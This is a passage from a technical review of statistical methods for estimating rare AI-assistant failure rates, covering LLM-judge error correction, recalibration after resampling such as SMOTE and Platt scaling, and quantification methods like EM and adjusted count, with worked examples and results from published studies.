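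They simulated a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test cases and 200 calibration cases. Their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the judge's raw rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy. On Chatbot Arena, the intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of random splits, but averaged 18 to 27 points wide. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced the difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, so the result was much less conclusive than the uncorrected difference had made it look.

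The formula also shows how to divide the calibration labels. When failures are rare, θ² is tiny, so errors in the sensitivity matter little and most labels should go to non-failures. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot set, such as ten cases from each class, to get rough error rates. For failures, their rule for the rest is

m_N / m_F ≈ (1/r − 1) × √(FPR / (1 − Se))

In the running example, the rule gives about 29 ordinary conversations per failure, or 1,933 ordinary conversations and 67 failures out of 2,000. The standard error falls from 0.35 points to 0.25. The rule uses the judge's raw rate because θ is unknown, but that rate is a poor estimate of θ when most flags are false alarms. With the true θ, the best ratio would be about 330 to 1, but the standard error would still be about 0.25.

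Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels on a random sample of the test data. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a judge with 90% sensitivity, corrected with Rogan-Gladen, would need a false positive rate below about 0.07% to meet the condition.

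Sometimes a developer only needs to show that the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit α on the true rate into a limit on the judge's rate, FPR + (Se − FPR) × α, and then lowers it to allow for uncertainty in the measured rates. Suppose the developer has 1,000 calibration labels from each class and accepts a 5% risk of approving an assistant that fails too often. From the judge's rate of 1.089%, the developer could then conclude that the true rate is below about 0.7%, or below about 0.12% if the judge's error rates were known exactly. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the oracle gap.

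Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce the uncertainty by adding constraints to maximum likelihood. They estimate the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, but keep each error rate within a 75% credible interval calculated from the human labels. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe model responses, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Fitting separate rates for groups sorted by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

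The constraints reduce variance but can add bias. Shen and colleagues analyzed the simpler case in which the error rates are fixed at assumed values, and found that the bias from a wrong value does not disappear as data accumulate. An error in the sensitivity matters θ/(1 − θ) times as much as an equal error in the false positive rate, so in the running example the error in the false positive rate matters 999 times as much. If the judge flags 10 of 1,000 ordinary calibration conversations, the credible interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.7% to 1.5%. A rate of 1.089%, well inside that interval, would produce all the flags even if there were no failures. The method also uses the share of failures in the human-labeled set, so that set needs to be a random sample, not an enriched one.

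### When the judge's error rates change

The Rogan-Gladen estimator is valid only if the judge errs equally often on calibration and deployment cases of the same class. Lee and colleagues consider this reasonable because developers use the same judge and prompt for both, but they acknowledge that the length or style of a response may affect the judge. Calibration and deployment conversations can differ in these ways even when the judge and prompt are the same.

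The assumption is most tempting when a developer wants to reuse one calibration set for several models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the resulting bias. For failure rates it is

bias = [θ × (change in Se) + (1 − θ) × (change in FPR)] / J

where J comes from the original calibration set. Suppose a new version of the assistant has the same failure rate of 0.1%, but writes in a style that raises the judge's false positive rate from 1% to 1.5%. The corrected rate would be 0.66%, and the developer would conclude that the new version fails more than six times as often.

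Fiedler found an error of this kind on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. The judge, Mistral Large, read a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But when the calibration set contained only Qwen's responses, Gemma was 33.0 points less accurate by the Rogan-Gladen estimate (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

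Using separate calibration sets for the two models removed the confident wrong answer, but the Rogan-Gladen interval then ran from −63.5 to 52.8 points. PPI++ with separate sets correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was too large. PPI++ cannot save labels by reusing another model's calibration set, because the estimate would be biased. Fiedler proves that removing this bias would require setting λ to 1/J, which turns PPI++ into Rogan-Gladen.

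Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. A small difference is not enough to justify sharing a calibration set. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero with both judges. But with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared calibration set put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was 0.3 points ahead.

Other evidence suggests that judges' error rates vary. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit using 6,642 human labels, found that the accuracy of safety judges changed with the model and the type of output, although people labeled only outputs that another judge had flagged. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge's overall error rate was 2.3% on MovieLens, 7.5% on Yelp and 21.8% on Amazon. Different class proportions could explain part of that variation, but Fiedler's results show large differences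 within a single class. Enrichment can also create such differences if the calibration set contains unusually blatant failures or hard non-failures.

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, then combining the corrected results. This requires enough human labels in each group. For rare failures, the developer can avoid relying on an old false positive rate by labeling a random sample of the conversations that the judge flags in deployment. The estimate is then

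θ = r × precision / Se

because r × precision is the share of all conversations that are true alarms. With 1,000 labeled flags and 1,000 calibration failures, the standard error in the running example is about 0.011 points, far lower than for any method in the table. But the sensitivity must still be the same for calibration and deployment failures. If it were 90% in the calibration set and 60% in deployment, the estimate would be a third too low.

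## Recalibrating models trained on resampled data, from 2001

A model trained on enriched data gives scores that are too high, but a developer who only needs to decide which conversations to review can keep the scores and move the threshold. Elkan (2001) proved in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that, for a classifier that outputs true probabilities, changing the class mix of the training data has the same effect on decisions as moving the threshold.

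The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, a conversation is worth reviewing when its probability of failure is at least

t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a missed failure is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, t is 1%. Many learning algorithms use a fixed threshold t₀ instead, usually 0.5. To make t₀ produce the decisions that t would have produced on the original data, the developer multiplies the number of ordinary conversations by

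[t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − t₀) / t₀]

which is 1/99 here. Out of 999,000 ordinary conversations, the developer would keep about 10,091, and a score of 0.5 from the resulting model would mean a risk of 1% in deployment. Giving every ordinary conversation a weight of 1/99 would do the same.

The balanced dataset of 2,000 conversations keeps 1 in 999 of the conversations without failures, so a score of 0.5 there means a risk of 0.1%. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if a missed failure is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Balancing the classes therefore sets the relative weight of the two errors, even if the developer didn't intend it to. To apply the 1% threshold to this dataset's scores, the developer would review every conversation that scores at least 0.91.

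Elkan's proof relies on another theorem, which converts a probability p that is right at prevalence b into the probability p′ that is right at prevalence b′:

p′ = b′ × (p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′)

This is the odds correction in another form, and it again turns 0.90 into 0.89%. In 2015 Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues derived the version for undersampling, which keeps every rare case and a random fraction a of the common ones. If the model's score is s, the corrected probability is

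p = a × s / (1 − s + a × s)

The developer needs to know only the fraction a for this, not the prevalence itself.

### Three ways to correct the probabilities

A developer needs probabilities that are correct in deployment, not just a moved threshold, to tell users their risk, add up risks to predict the number of failures, or let several teams set their own thresholds. There are three common ways to get these probabilities.

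The analytic offset, in any of the forms above, requires only the sampling fractions. It corrects the class mix but leaves the model's other errors unchanged.

Platt scaling learns the correction from data. John Platt devised it in 1999 to turn the scores of support vector machines, classifiers that look for a wide gap between the classes, into probabilities. In the form best suited to resampled data, the developer fits a logistic regression to labeled cases that the model did not train on:

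log-odds of failure = A + B × log-odds of the model's score

The offset is the special case in which B is 1 and A is −6.91. If the held-out cases are a random sample from deployment, the developer does not need to know how the training set was assembled. The method therefore works even when the training failures were hand-written, although it can't improve a model that ranks conversations badly. Its weakness is that it needs many labels, since a random sample with 100 failures would contain about 100,000 conversations.

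A weighted calibration set largely avoids that drawback. The developer holds back, say, 100 failures and 100 ordinary conversations from the enriched dataset and fits the same regression, giving each failure a weight of 1 and each ordinary conversation a weight of 999. Like the offset, this method requires known sampling fractions, and the uneven weights make the fit less precise, as in a case-control regression. If a straight line fits well, it is better to fit it without weights and then subtract 6.91.

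Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfident neural networks, divides the log-odds by a single number T. On its own it can't correct for enrichment. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, and dividing zero by any T leaves the score at 0.5, but the right probability in deployment is 0.1%. The developer has to choose T on the enriched held-out cases and then apply the offset.

### Why an overconfident model needs more than an offset

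Suppose a network's log-odds are twice what they should be on the enriched dataset. It then gives a score of 0.988 to conversations that fail 90% of the time in that dataset, and 0.012 to those that fail 10% of the time.

| Score | True rate on the enriched set | Offset alone | T = 2, then offset | True rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.988 | 90% | 7.5% | 0.89% | 0.89% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
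| 0.012 | 10% | 0.0012% | 0.011% | 0.011% |

With only the offset applied, the predicted risk is about eight times too high at the top of the range and nine times too low at the bottom. A different offset would improve one end and make the other worse.

Many researchers who undersample apply Platt scaling to the model's probability instead of its log-odds. In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) prove that this cannot calibrate a model that is perfect on the undersampled data, because the correct log-odds are a linear function of the model's log-odds. Scaling the probability also caps the corrected risk, since a probability can't exceed 1. In their simulations, this led to severe underestimates for the cases most likely to be positive.

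They simulated data with known true risks and gave four imaginary models different kinds of error. The next table shows the typical error in the corrected risk (root mean squared error, in percentage points) when the average risk was 2.1% and the calibration set had a million cases. The smooth curve method is Platt scaling with a flexible curve in place of the straight line.

| Model's error on the undersampled data | Offset | Platt on probabilities | Platt on log-odds | Smooth curve on log-odds |
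|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Scores too close to 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Scores too close to 0 or 1 | 5.69 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Random noise | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

For the overconfident model, the offset's typical error was more than twice the average risk. Platt scaling on probabilities did best for the underconfident model because Phelps and colleagues gave that model exactly the S-shaped error the method assumes. This could mislead a developer choosing between models, because the underconfident model would look better than the perfect one after ordinary Platt scaling.

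They recommend the smooth curve on the log-odds, but it needs many positive cases. With an average risk of 0.22% and 100,000 calibration cases, or about 220 positives, its error for the perfect model was two and a half times that of the straight line. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function and assumes almost nothing about the shape, did even worse in that setting. *Beta calibration* (2017) also warns that isotonic regression overfits small datasets. With only a few hundred failures for calibration, a straight line on the log-odds is probably the best choice.

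### Why SMOTE has no exact inverse

SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique, balances a dataset by inventing rare cases. It takes a real failure x, picks another failure x′ from among its nearest neighbors (usually the closest five), and places a new case at a random point on the line between them:

new case = x + u × (x′ − x), with u drawn at random between 0 and 1

Elkan's theorems hold only if the distribution of cases within each class stays the same. Random deletion and random copying preserve it on average. SMOTE fills the gaps between real failures and never goes beyond them, so the failures in the balanced dataset have a new distribution, Q(x | F). The exact correction then has an extra factor:

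deployment odds = dataset odds × (deployment prior odds / dataset prior odds) × P(x | F) / Q(x | F)

This factor differs from case to case, so no constant can replace it. To calculate it, the developer would have to know how real failures are distributed, and a developer who knew that would have little need for invented ones. Some invented cases may also be impossible. *Tipping the Balance* points out that interpolation can produce meaningless categories or combinations of laboratory values that no patient could have.

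The same study's results show how far SMOTE departs from the offset. It reports each model's calibration intercept, roughly the amount by which the predicted log-odds need to move to be right on average. The intercept is zero for a well-calibrated model and negative for one that overestimates risk. If balancing only changed the class mix, the intercept would be minus the log of the ratio of common to rare cases. Here are four of the models that were well calibrated before resampling:

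| Task and model | Expected intercept | Undersampling | Copying | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Diabetes survey, neural network | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death in intensive care, boosted trees | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

For logistic regression, all three methods shift the risks by the expected amount. For boosted trees, which add many small decision trees together, SMOTE shifts them by much less. Subtracting the full offset from the intensive-care model after SMOTE would make its odds about 14 times too low. Copying also had a weak effect on that model, although in theory it can be reversed exactly. A likely reason is that a flexible model can fit the copied patients individually without raising its predictions for new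 patients who resemble them. Recalibrating on held-out data is therefore safer than subtracting the offset for flexible models trained on copied or synthetic cases.

### Clinical tests of resampling

Most of the evidence on whether resampling is worthwhile comes from medicine, where doctors act on the predicted risk itself. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated 24 scenarios with logistic regression, varying the numbers of patients and predictors and the share of patients with the disease. They drew 2,000 training sets for each scenario and tested the models on 100,000 new patients at the original prevalence. Undersampling, copying and SMOTE never raised the median AUC, and undersampling often lowered it. The resampled models' median calibration intercepts were −4.5 or lower when 1% of patients had the disease and −2.1 or lower when 10% did, close to the expected −4.60 and −2.20.

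Re-estimating only the intercept brought the medians back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except for a regression with 24 predictors that undersampling had left with about 25 patients of each kind. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent copying, also made the predictions too extreme, which a new intercept can't fix.

The same team also used records of 3,369 premenopausal women with tumors on or near an ovary, 20% of which were malignant. AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without resampling. At a threshold of 0.5, the models trained on the original data detected only about 30% of the cancers, the kind of result that leads people to resample. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of cancers in the training set, gave about the same sensitivity and specificity as resampling, with both between 69% and 78%. But if doctors had used the resampled models' risk estimates without correcting them and referred every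 woman with a risk above 30%, they would have done more harm than good, as judged by a measure that weighs unnecessary referrals against correct ones.

Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, worked out the theory for random undersampling and oversampling and proposed an estimator that converts the predictions back. In simulations and on data from the International Stroke Trial, the uncorrected predictions were very poorly calibrated, and the converted ones were generally much better calibrated. The AUC stayed the same because the conversion doesn't change the order of the patients.

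Logistic regression is a simple model, so Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the test to six algorithms in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. They trained each algorithm without resampling and with four kinds of resampling, which gave 30 models in each of 18 scenarios. No kind of resampling improved calibration on average. When 2% of patients had the event, however, every kind improved the AUC of support vector machines and of random forests (averages of many decision trees). Resampling lowered the AUC of boosted trees and of two algorithms with undersampling built in.

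Carriero and colleagues report that recalibration often failed to correct the miscalibration caused by resampling, but they re-estimated only the intercept. Because they fitted it to the same patients on whom they measured calibration, the average predicted risk was bound to be correct, but predictions that were too extreme remained so. Platt scaling on the log-odds would also have adjusted the slope, so the result reflects the limits of adjusting the intercept more than the limits of recalibration in general. Even so, after the intercept was corrected, support vector machines and random forests trained on undersampled data sometimes had slightly better AUC and calibration than those trained without resampling. On real intensive-care records, with 976 patients for training and 33,122 for validation, all the resampled models overestimated the risk of death, and resampling improved AUC only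 for support vector machines.

Yang (2022) noted that earlier studies for and against resampling had used small datasets. *Tipping the Balance* covers ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, and its test data kept the original prevalence, which ranged from 1.9% to 34.9%. The median change in AUC was −0.002 for copying and −0.01 for SMOTE, with no significant change for undersampling. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, rose by between 0.029 and 0.080, so predictions got worse. The published abstract reports a fall of up to 0.10 in the area under the precision-recall curve, but this is probably a misprint, because the individual results imply a typical fall of about 0.01 for copying and undersampling.

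Undersampling did improve the AUC of one model, a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, from 0.88 to 0.91. Its precision-recall area fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so the improvement was not at the top of the ranking. Its Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118, but the study did not test recalibration, which might have reversed much of that rise.

### A study that found large gains

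Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, reached the opposite conclusion. They predicted unplanned readmission within 30 days for 7,570 urology patients at an Amsterdam hospital, 10% of whom had one. Their random forest's AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.93 with SMOTE and to 0.96 with ADASYN, a related method that also creates artificial cases. Their neural network's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.93 with either method.

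They set aside a test set that kept the natural 90 to 10 split, but they describe calculating performance by five-fold cross-validation on each resampled dataset, in which the test folds are resampled too. Their figures fit that description. After undersampling to equal classes, logistic regression had a precision of 70%, a sensitivity of 66% and an AUC of 0.77. At a prevalence of 10%, that precision and sensitivity would imply a false positive rate of about 3%, and a ROC curve of the usual shape through that point would have an area of at least 0.81, which is above the reported AUC. On balanced data the three figures are compatible. The precision at the natural prevalence would then be about 21%, so the apparent rise from 53% on the original data came from the change in prevalence.

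The synthetic patients probably explain the rise in AUC, whereas prevalence does not. SMOTE places each synthetic patient between two real ones, so if it runs before the data are split, a synthetic patient in the test set may lie between two patients in the training set. A flexible model can recognize such cases easily. Undersampling creates no synthetic patients, and it raised the random forest's AUC only from 0.82 to 0.83 and left that of logistic regression unchanged. The neural network and the support vector machine improved somewhat more after undersampling, by 0.04 and 0.06. The support vector machine's gain agrees with the simulations of Carriero and colleagues, but here it was estimated by cross-validation in just over 1,000 patients.

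### What resampling buys when the threshold can move

Resampling owes much of its good reputation to comparisons at a fixed threshold of 0.5, where a model trained on rare events without resampling flags almost nothing. *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* (2013) analyzes the average of sensitivity and specificity, which weights the two classes equally. Under mild conditions, applying a well-chosen threshold to a good probability estimate and training with a loss that balances the classes both approach the best possible value as data accumulate, so balancing has no long-run advantage even on the measure that suits it best.

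In a finite sample, resampling can still change what the model learns. Elkan expected the effect to be small for the standard methods of 2001. A naive Bayes classifier models each class separately, so a new class mix changes only its estimate of the prevalence. For decision trees, he proved that the class mix does not affect the splits chosen by one rule, based on a square root. It can affect the splits chosen by other rules, such as the entropy measure in the C4.5 program, but he argued that the effect is usually small. The exception was pruning, which removes branches that seem not to help. If one class is rare, pruning can reduce the tree to a single leaf that assigns every case to the common class. Elkan's remedy was to prune little or not at all and to smooth the probabilities. He also advised training on the data as given.

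For other learners, the effect of undersampling varies. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When Is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?*, trace it to the sample size, the degree of imbalance and the variance of the classifier, meaning how much its predictions change from one training sample to another. Discarding data raises that variance, so undersampling must improve the ranking enough to compensate. The clinical studies suggest that it sometimes does for support vector machines and random forests when events are very rare, but seldom for logistic regression or boosted trees. Developers can check by comparing AUC, or precision at a chosen sensitivity, with and without undersampling on test data that has not been resampled. Undersampling also reduces computation, which may justify it when there are millions of common cases and the ranking is no worse.

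All these comparisons start from a dataset already labeled at its natural prevalence, so the alternative to resampling is to use all of it. For a developer who searches for failures before paying for labels, the alternative is a random sample of the same size, which would contain fewer failures, and no choice of threshold could make up for the missing ones.

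## Estimating prevalence from unlabeled deployment data, from 2002

The developer in the running example can calculate the offset as ln 999 because they know that 0.1% of conversations in deployment are failures. Someone who has collected 1,000 failures and 1,000 ordinary conversations usually doesn't know this. But deployment supplies plenty of unlabeled conversations, and a model trained on the enriched dataset can score them. Quantification methods infer the prevalence from those scores, usually by assuming prior shift.

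### Why counting flags is biased

The obvious method, running a detector and counting its flags, can misestimate prevalence. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 1.089% of the conversations in deployment, just as the judge with those error rates did. Damke and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, point out that classifying and counting have different aims. A good classifier makes few errors in total, while a count is right whenever false alarms and misses are equal in number, however many there are. The detector's count is too high in deployment, where it has 9,990 false alarms and 100 misses, and too low on the enriched dataset, where it has 10 false alarms and 100 misses. The two errors balance only at a prevalence of 9.1%.

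Averaging the model's probabilities doesn't help. Of the conversations that the detector flags in the enriched dataset, 900 of 910 are failures, and of those it doesn't flag, 100 of 1,090 are. A calibrated model that knows only the flag would therefore give probabilities of 98.9% and 9.17%. Their average over the deployment traffic is

0.01089 × 0.989 + 0.98911 × 0.0917 = 0.1015

or about 10%. This is worse than the count, because every score still reflects a dataset in which half the conversations are failures.

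### The expectation-maximization algorithm

Correcting the scores requires the prevalence, and estimating the prevalence requires corrected scores. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, solved this by alternating between the two. Their method is a case of expectation-maximization (EM), a general technique for fitting models when some of the data, here the labels, are missing. It starts with the dataset's own prevalence as the estimate and repeats two steps:

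1. Correct every deployment score to the current estimate of the prevalence, using the odds correction.
2. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate.

In the running example, the first estimate is 50%, so the first correction changes nothing and the average remains 10.15%. In the second iteration, the prior odds are 0.1015/0.8985 = 0.113. For a flagged conversation, the odds fall from 90 to 90 × 0.113 = 10.2, a probability of 91.0%. For an unflagged one, they fall from 0.101 to 0.0114, a probability of 1.13%. The new average is 0.01089 × 0.910 + 0.98911 × 0.0113, or 2.11%.

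| Iteration | Estimate going in | Flagged | Unflagged | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98.9% | 9.17% | 10.15% |
| 2 | 10.15% | 91.0% | 1.13% | 2.11% |
| 3 | 2.11% | 66.0% | 0.22% | 0.93% |
| 5 | 0.59% | 35.0% | 0.06% | 0.44% |
| 20 | 0.14% | 11.0% | 0.01% | 0.13% |

The estimate slowly converges to the true value of 0.1%, and by then the algorithm has also corrected every score. In simulations by Saerens and colleagues, where the true prevalence was between 10% and 90%, the algorithm needed at most five iterations. Stopping after five iterations here would overstate the failure rate more than fourfold.

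They trained small neural networks on balanced data and compared EM with the older method of correcting the count for the classifier's error rates. On artificial data with a true prevalence of 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the older method 18.1%. On medical data with a true prevalence of 20%, EM estimated 24.8% for diabetes (older method 31.3%), 18.0% for breast cancer (26.2%) and 24.6% for liver disorders (21.5%). They measured the error rates on the training cases, which probably understated the errors and made the older method's correction too small.

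Training the networks on fewer labeled cases made both methods somewhat less accurate, while shrinking the unlabeled set from 1,000 cases to 100 had very little effect.

### Adjusted count and its matrix form

Machine-learning researchers call the older method adjusted count. It is the Rogan-Gladen correction with the detector in place of the judge. Several fields found it independently. Damke and Hüllermeier trace the two-class version to at least 1966, and Forman made it a standard tool for estimating class proportions from 2005 onward. In *Quantifying counts and costs via classification* (2008), Forman was interested in tracking changes over time, such as those in the monthly prevalence of influenza.

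Forman also varied the detector's threshold to make the formula more stable. One of his rules is to pick the threshold with the largest denominator, Se − FPR. Another, median sweep, is to apply the formula at many thresholds and take the median result. Choosing the largest denominator works poorly when failures are rare. The example's detector has a denominator of 0.89, compared with 0.599 for the more cautious detector, which has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. But with 1,000 labeled ordinary conversations, uncertainty about the false positive rate contributes a standard error of 0.35 percentage points for the first detector and 0.17 for the second.

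With more than two classes, the formula becomes a system of linear equations. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, called this black-box shift estimation. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of labeled cases that the classifier puts in class i and that truly belong to class j. Let μ list the shares of deployment traffic that the classifier puts in each class, and let w list the classes' importance weights. Then

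C × w = μ, so w = C⁻¹ × μ

In the running example, with failures first, the equations are

0.450 × w(F) + 0.005 × w(N) = 0.01089

0.050 × w(F) + 0.495 × w(N) = 0.98911

and the solution is w(F) = 0.002 and w(N) = 1.998, the weights that the developer could previously calculate only by knowing the prevalence. The classifier can be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated, provided that C has an inverse. C has none if, for example, the classifier treats two kinds of failure identically, since the traffic then gives no clue to their separate shares.

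Sampling error can push the solution below zero. Setting negative values to zero is common, but it biases the estimate upward when failures are rare. In the judge example, about 42% of calibration sets gave a negative rate. Setting those rates to zero would raise the average estimate to about 0.2%, twice the true rate.

### Maximum likelihood and calibration

EM finds the prevalence that makes the deployment scores most likely, but it assumes the scores are calibrated. Neural networks are often overconfident, and when they are, uncorrected EM does worse than black-box estimation. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019), Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar therefore calibrated the scores on held-out data before running EM. Temperature scaling alone was often not enough, so they added a constant for each class. With two classes,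 this bias-corrected version is Platt scaling.

They tested the methods on standard image collections and scans of diabetic eye disease. The table gives the median squared error in the estimated weights for three of their settings. The methods in the last two columns also use bias-corrected calibration, and the regularized method adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards 1.

| Data | EM, uncalibrated | EM, temperature only | EM, bias-corrected | Black-box | Regularized black-box |
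|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 image classes, large shift | 0.0080 | 0.0069 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| Eye scans, healthy share from 73% to 90% | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 100 image classes, small shift | 0.363 | 0.139 | 0.088 | 0.097 | 0.073 |

EM with bias correction performed best in most settings, but not in the last row, where the penalty helps because the true weights are close to 1. The penalty would hurt the developer in the running example, whose failures should have a weight of 0.002.

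Alexandari and colleagues also proved that the likelihood is concave, so EM can't get stuck at a local peak, a possibility Saerens and colleagues had left open. Alexandari and colleagues further advised setting the dataset prevalence in the odds correction to the model's average calibrated score on held-out data, not the share of failures among the labels. If a model's scores average 52% on a balanced set, using 50% would make EM's estimate shift even when the true prevalence hadn't changed.

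Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, showed that the two families solve the same problem. Take any summary z of a conversation, such as the detector's flag or the model's exact score. Under prior shift, with θ as the prevalence in deployment,

share of z in deployment = θ × P(z | F) + (1 − θ) × P(z | N)

Both families estimate θ by making the two sides match. Black-box estimation reduces each conversation to its predicted class and solves the equations directly, while maximum likelihood can use the full calibrated score. EM and adjusted count both gave 0.1% in the worked example because the model had only two scores, one for flagged conversations and one for the rest.

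The confusion matrix is thus a crude calibration that replaces each score with the average for its predicted class. When Garg and colleagues applied maximum likelihood to only these crude scores, it did about as well as black-box estimation. With finer calibrated scores, its mean squared error was two to ten times lower. The advantage therefore comes from the detail in the scores rather than from the likelihood. They also split the estimate's error into a part that shrinks as the unlabeled traffic grows and a part caused by miscalibration, which more traffic does not reduce.

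### Comparisons of quantification methods

Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, ran 24 methods on 40 datasets, more than five million runs in all. The two-class tests varied the prevalence in both the training and the test data. These are the average errors in the estimated prevalence for some of the methods:

| Method | Average error, percentage points |
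|---|---|
| Median sweep | 4.4 |
| Forman's mixture model | 4.5 |
| EM | 6.7 |
| Adjusted count, default threshold | 16 |
| Average of uncorrected probabilities | 24 |
| Plain count | 26 |

Forman's mixture model finds the mixture of the class score distributions that best fits the whole distribution of scores in the unlabeled data. Several related methods did about as well, and no method was best in every case. Median sweep and adjusted count use the same formula, so the gap between their results shows how much the threshold matters. A classifier trained on 5% positives may flag almost nothing at its default threshold, which leaves the formula's denominator close to zero. EM ranked among the best methods when there were more than two classes. In these runs it used logistic regression probabilities without the further calibration that Alexandari and colleagues recommend.

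*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) introduced Precise Quantifier, a Bayesian method that sorts the scores into eight bins and estimates how failures and non-failures spread across them. The paper tested it on three two-class datasets from LeQua, a public quantification competition with rounds in 2022 and 2024, and on product reviews, film reviews and data on HIV's resistance to antibodies. Precise Quantifier's 90% intervals were the narrowest in nearly all the tests while still containing the true prevalence often enough. EM with calibrated scores had the second-narrowest intervals, and its estimates were closer to the true prevalence than the new method's on the LeQua and review data.

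Precise Quantifier did best with a strong classifier and at least half as many labeled cases as unlabeled ones. A developer with 2,000 labels and a million conversations has far fewer labels than that, so EM with good calibration is probably the better choice of the two. Igiraneza and colleagues also found that stronger classifiers give better estimates. Schumacher and colleagues had seen little benefit from tuning their classifiers, but they hadn't looked at how wide the intervals were.

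Newer methods replace the bins with smooth curves. In *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, Moreo, González and del Coz (2026) tested one such method on 42 datasets with 2 to 100 classes and found it competitive with the best existing methods. The baselines included EM.

### Failure rates near one in a thousand

An average error of 4.4 points is tolerable if the prevalence is 30%, but it is 44 times the prevalence in the running example. The comparisons provide little evidence about rates that low. The lowest nonzero prevalence in the two-class tests of Schumacher and colleagues was 1%, and Igiraneza and colleagues varied theirs in steps of 1% outside the LeQua data. Each LeQua test sample has 250 cases, so the lowest nonzero prevalence it can have is 0.4%. None of these studies used AI failures as the rare class. Whether the methods work for AI failures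 at rates of one in a thousand or below is therefore an open question, and the arithmetic gives reason to doubt that they do.

Suppose the model in the EM example gives flagged conversations a score of 99.2% instead of the correct 98.9%. This 0.3-point error would be negligible for most purposes, but it raises EM's prevalence estimate to about 0.4%, four times the true value. A score of 98.9% implies one ordinary conversation for every 90 failures among the flags in the enriched dataset, while 99.2% implies one for every 124. The higher score therefore implies fewer false alarms in deployment, and EM counts the surplus flags as failures. A score of 98.5% implies more false alarms in deployment than there are flags, so the estimate falls to zero.

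Errors of this size are hard to avoid. The detector flags ten of 1,000 ordinary conversations on average, but a calibration set in which it flagged seven would give a score of 99.2%, and one in which it flagged fourteen would give 98.5%. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the prevalence would take about 1.25 million labeled ordinary conversations, while labeling a random sample from deployment and counting the failures would take only about 100,000. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, about 12,000 ordinary conversations would be enough, so inferring prevalence from unlabeled traffic is attractive only when false alarms are rarer than failures. Otherwise it is better to label some of the flagged deployment conversations, as in the correction for a judge's errors.

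Changes in prevalence are easier to estimate than its level. If the detector's error rates stay the same from month to month, a mistake in the assumed false positive rate affects every month's estimate almost equally. A rise in the share of cases flagged from 1.089% to 1.178% then means the failure rate has risen by 0.1 percentage points, whatever its starting level. However, a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 1.089% would produce the same increase in flags.

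### When deployment differs in other ways

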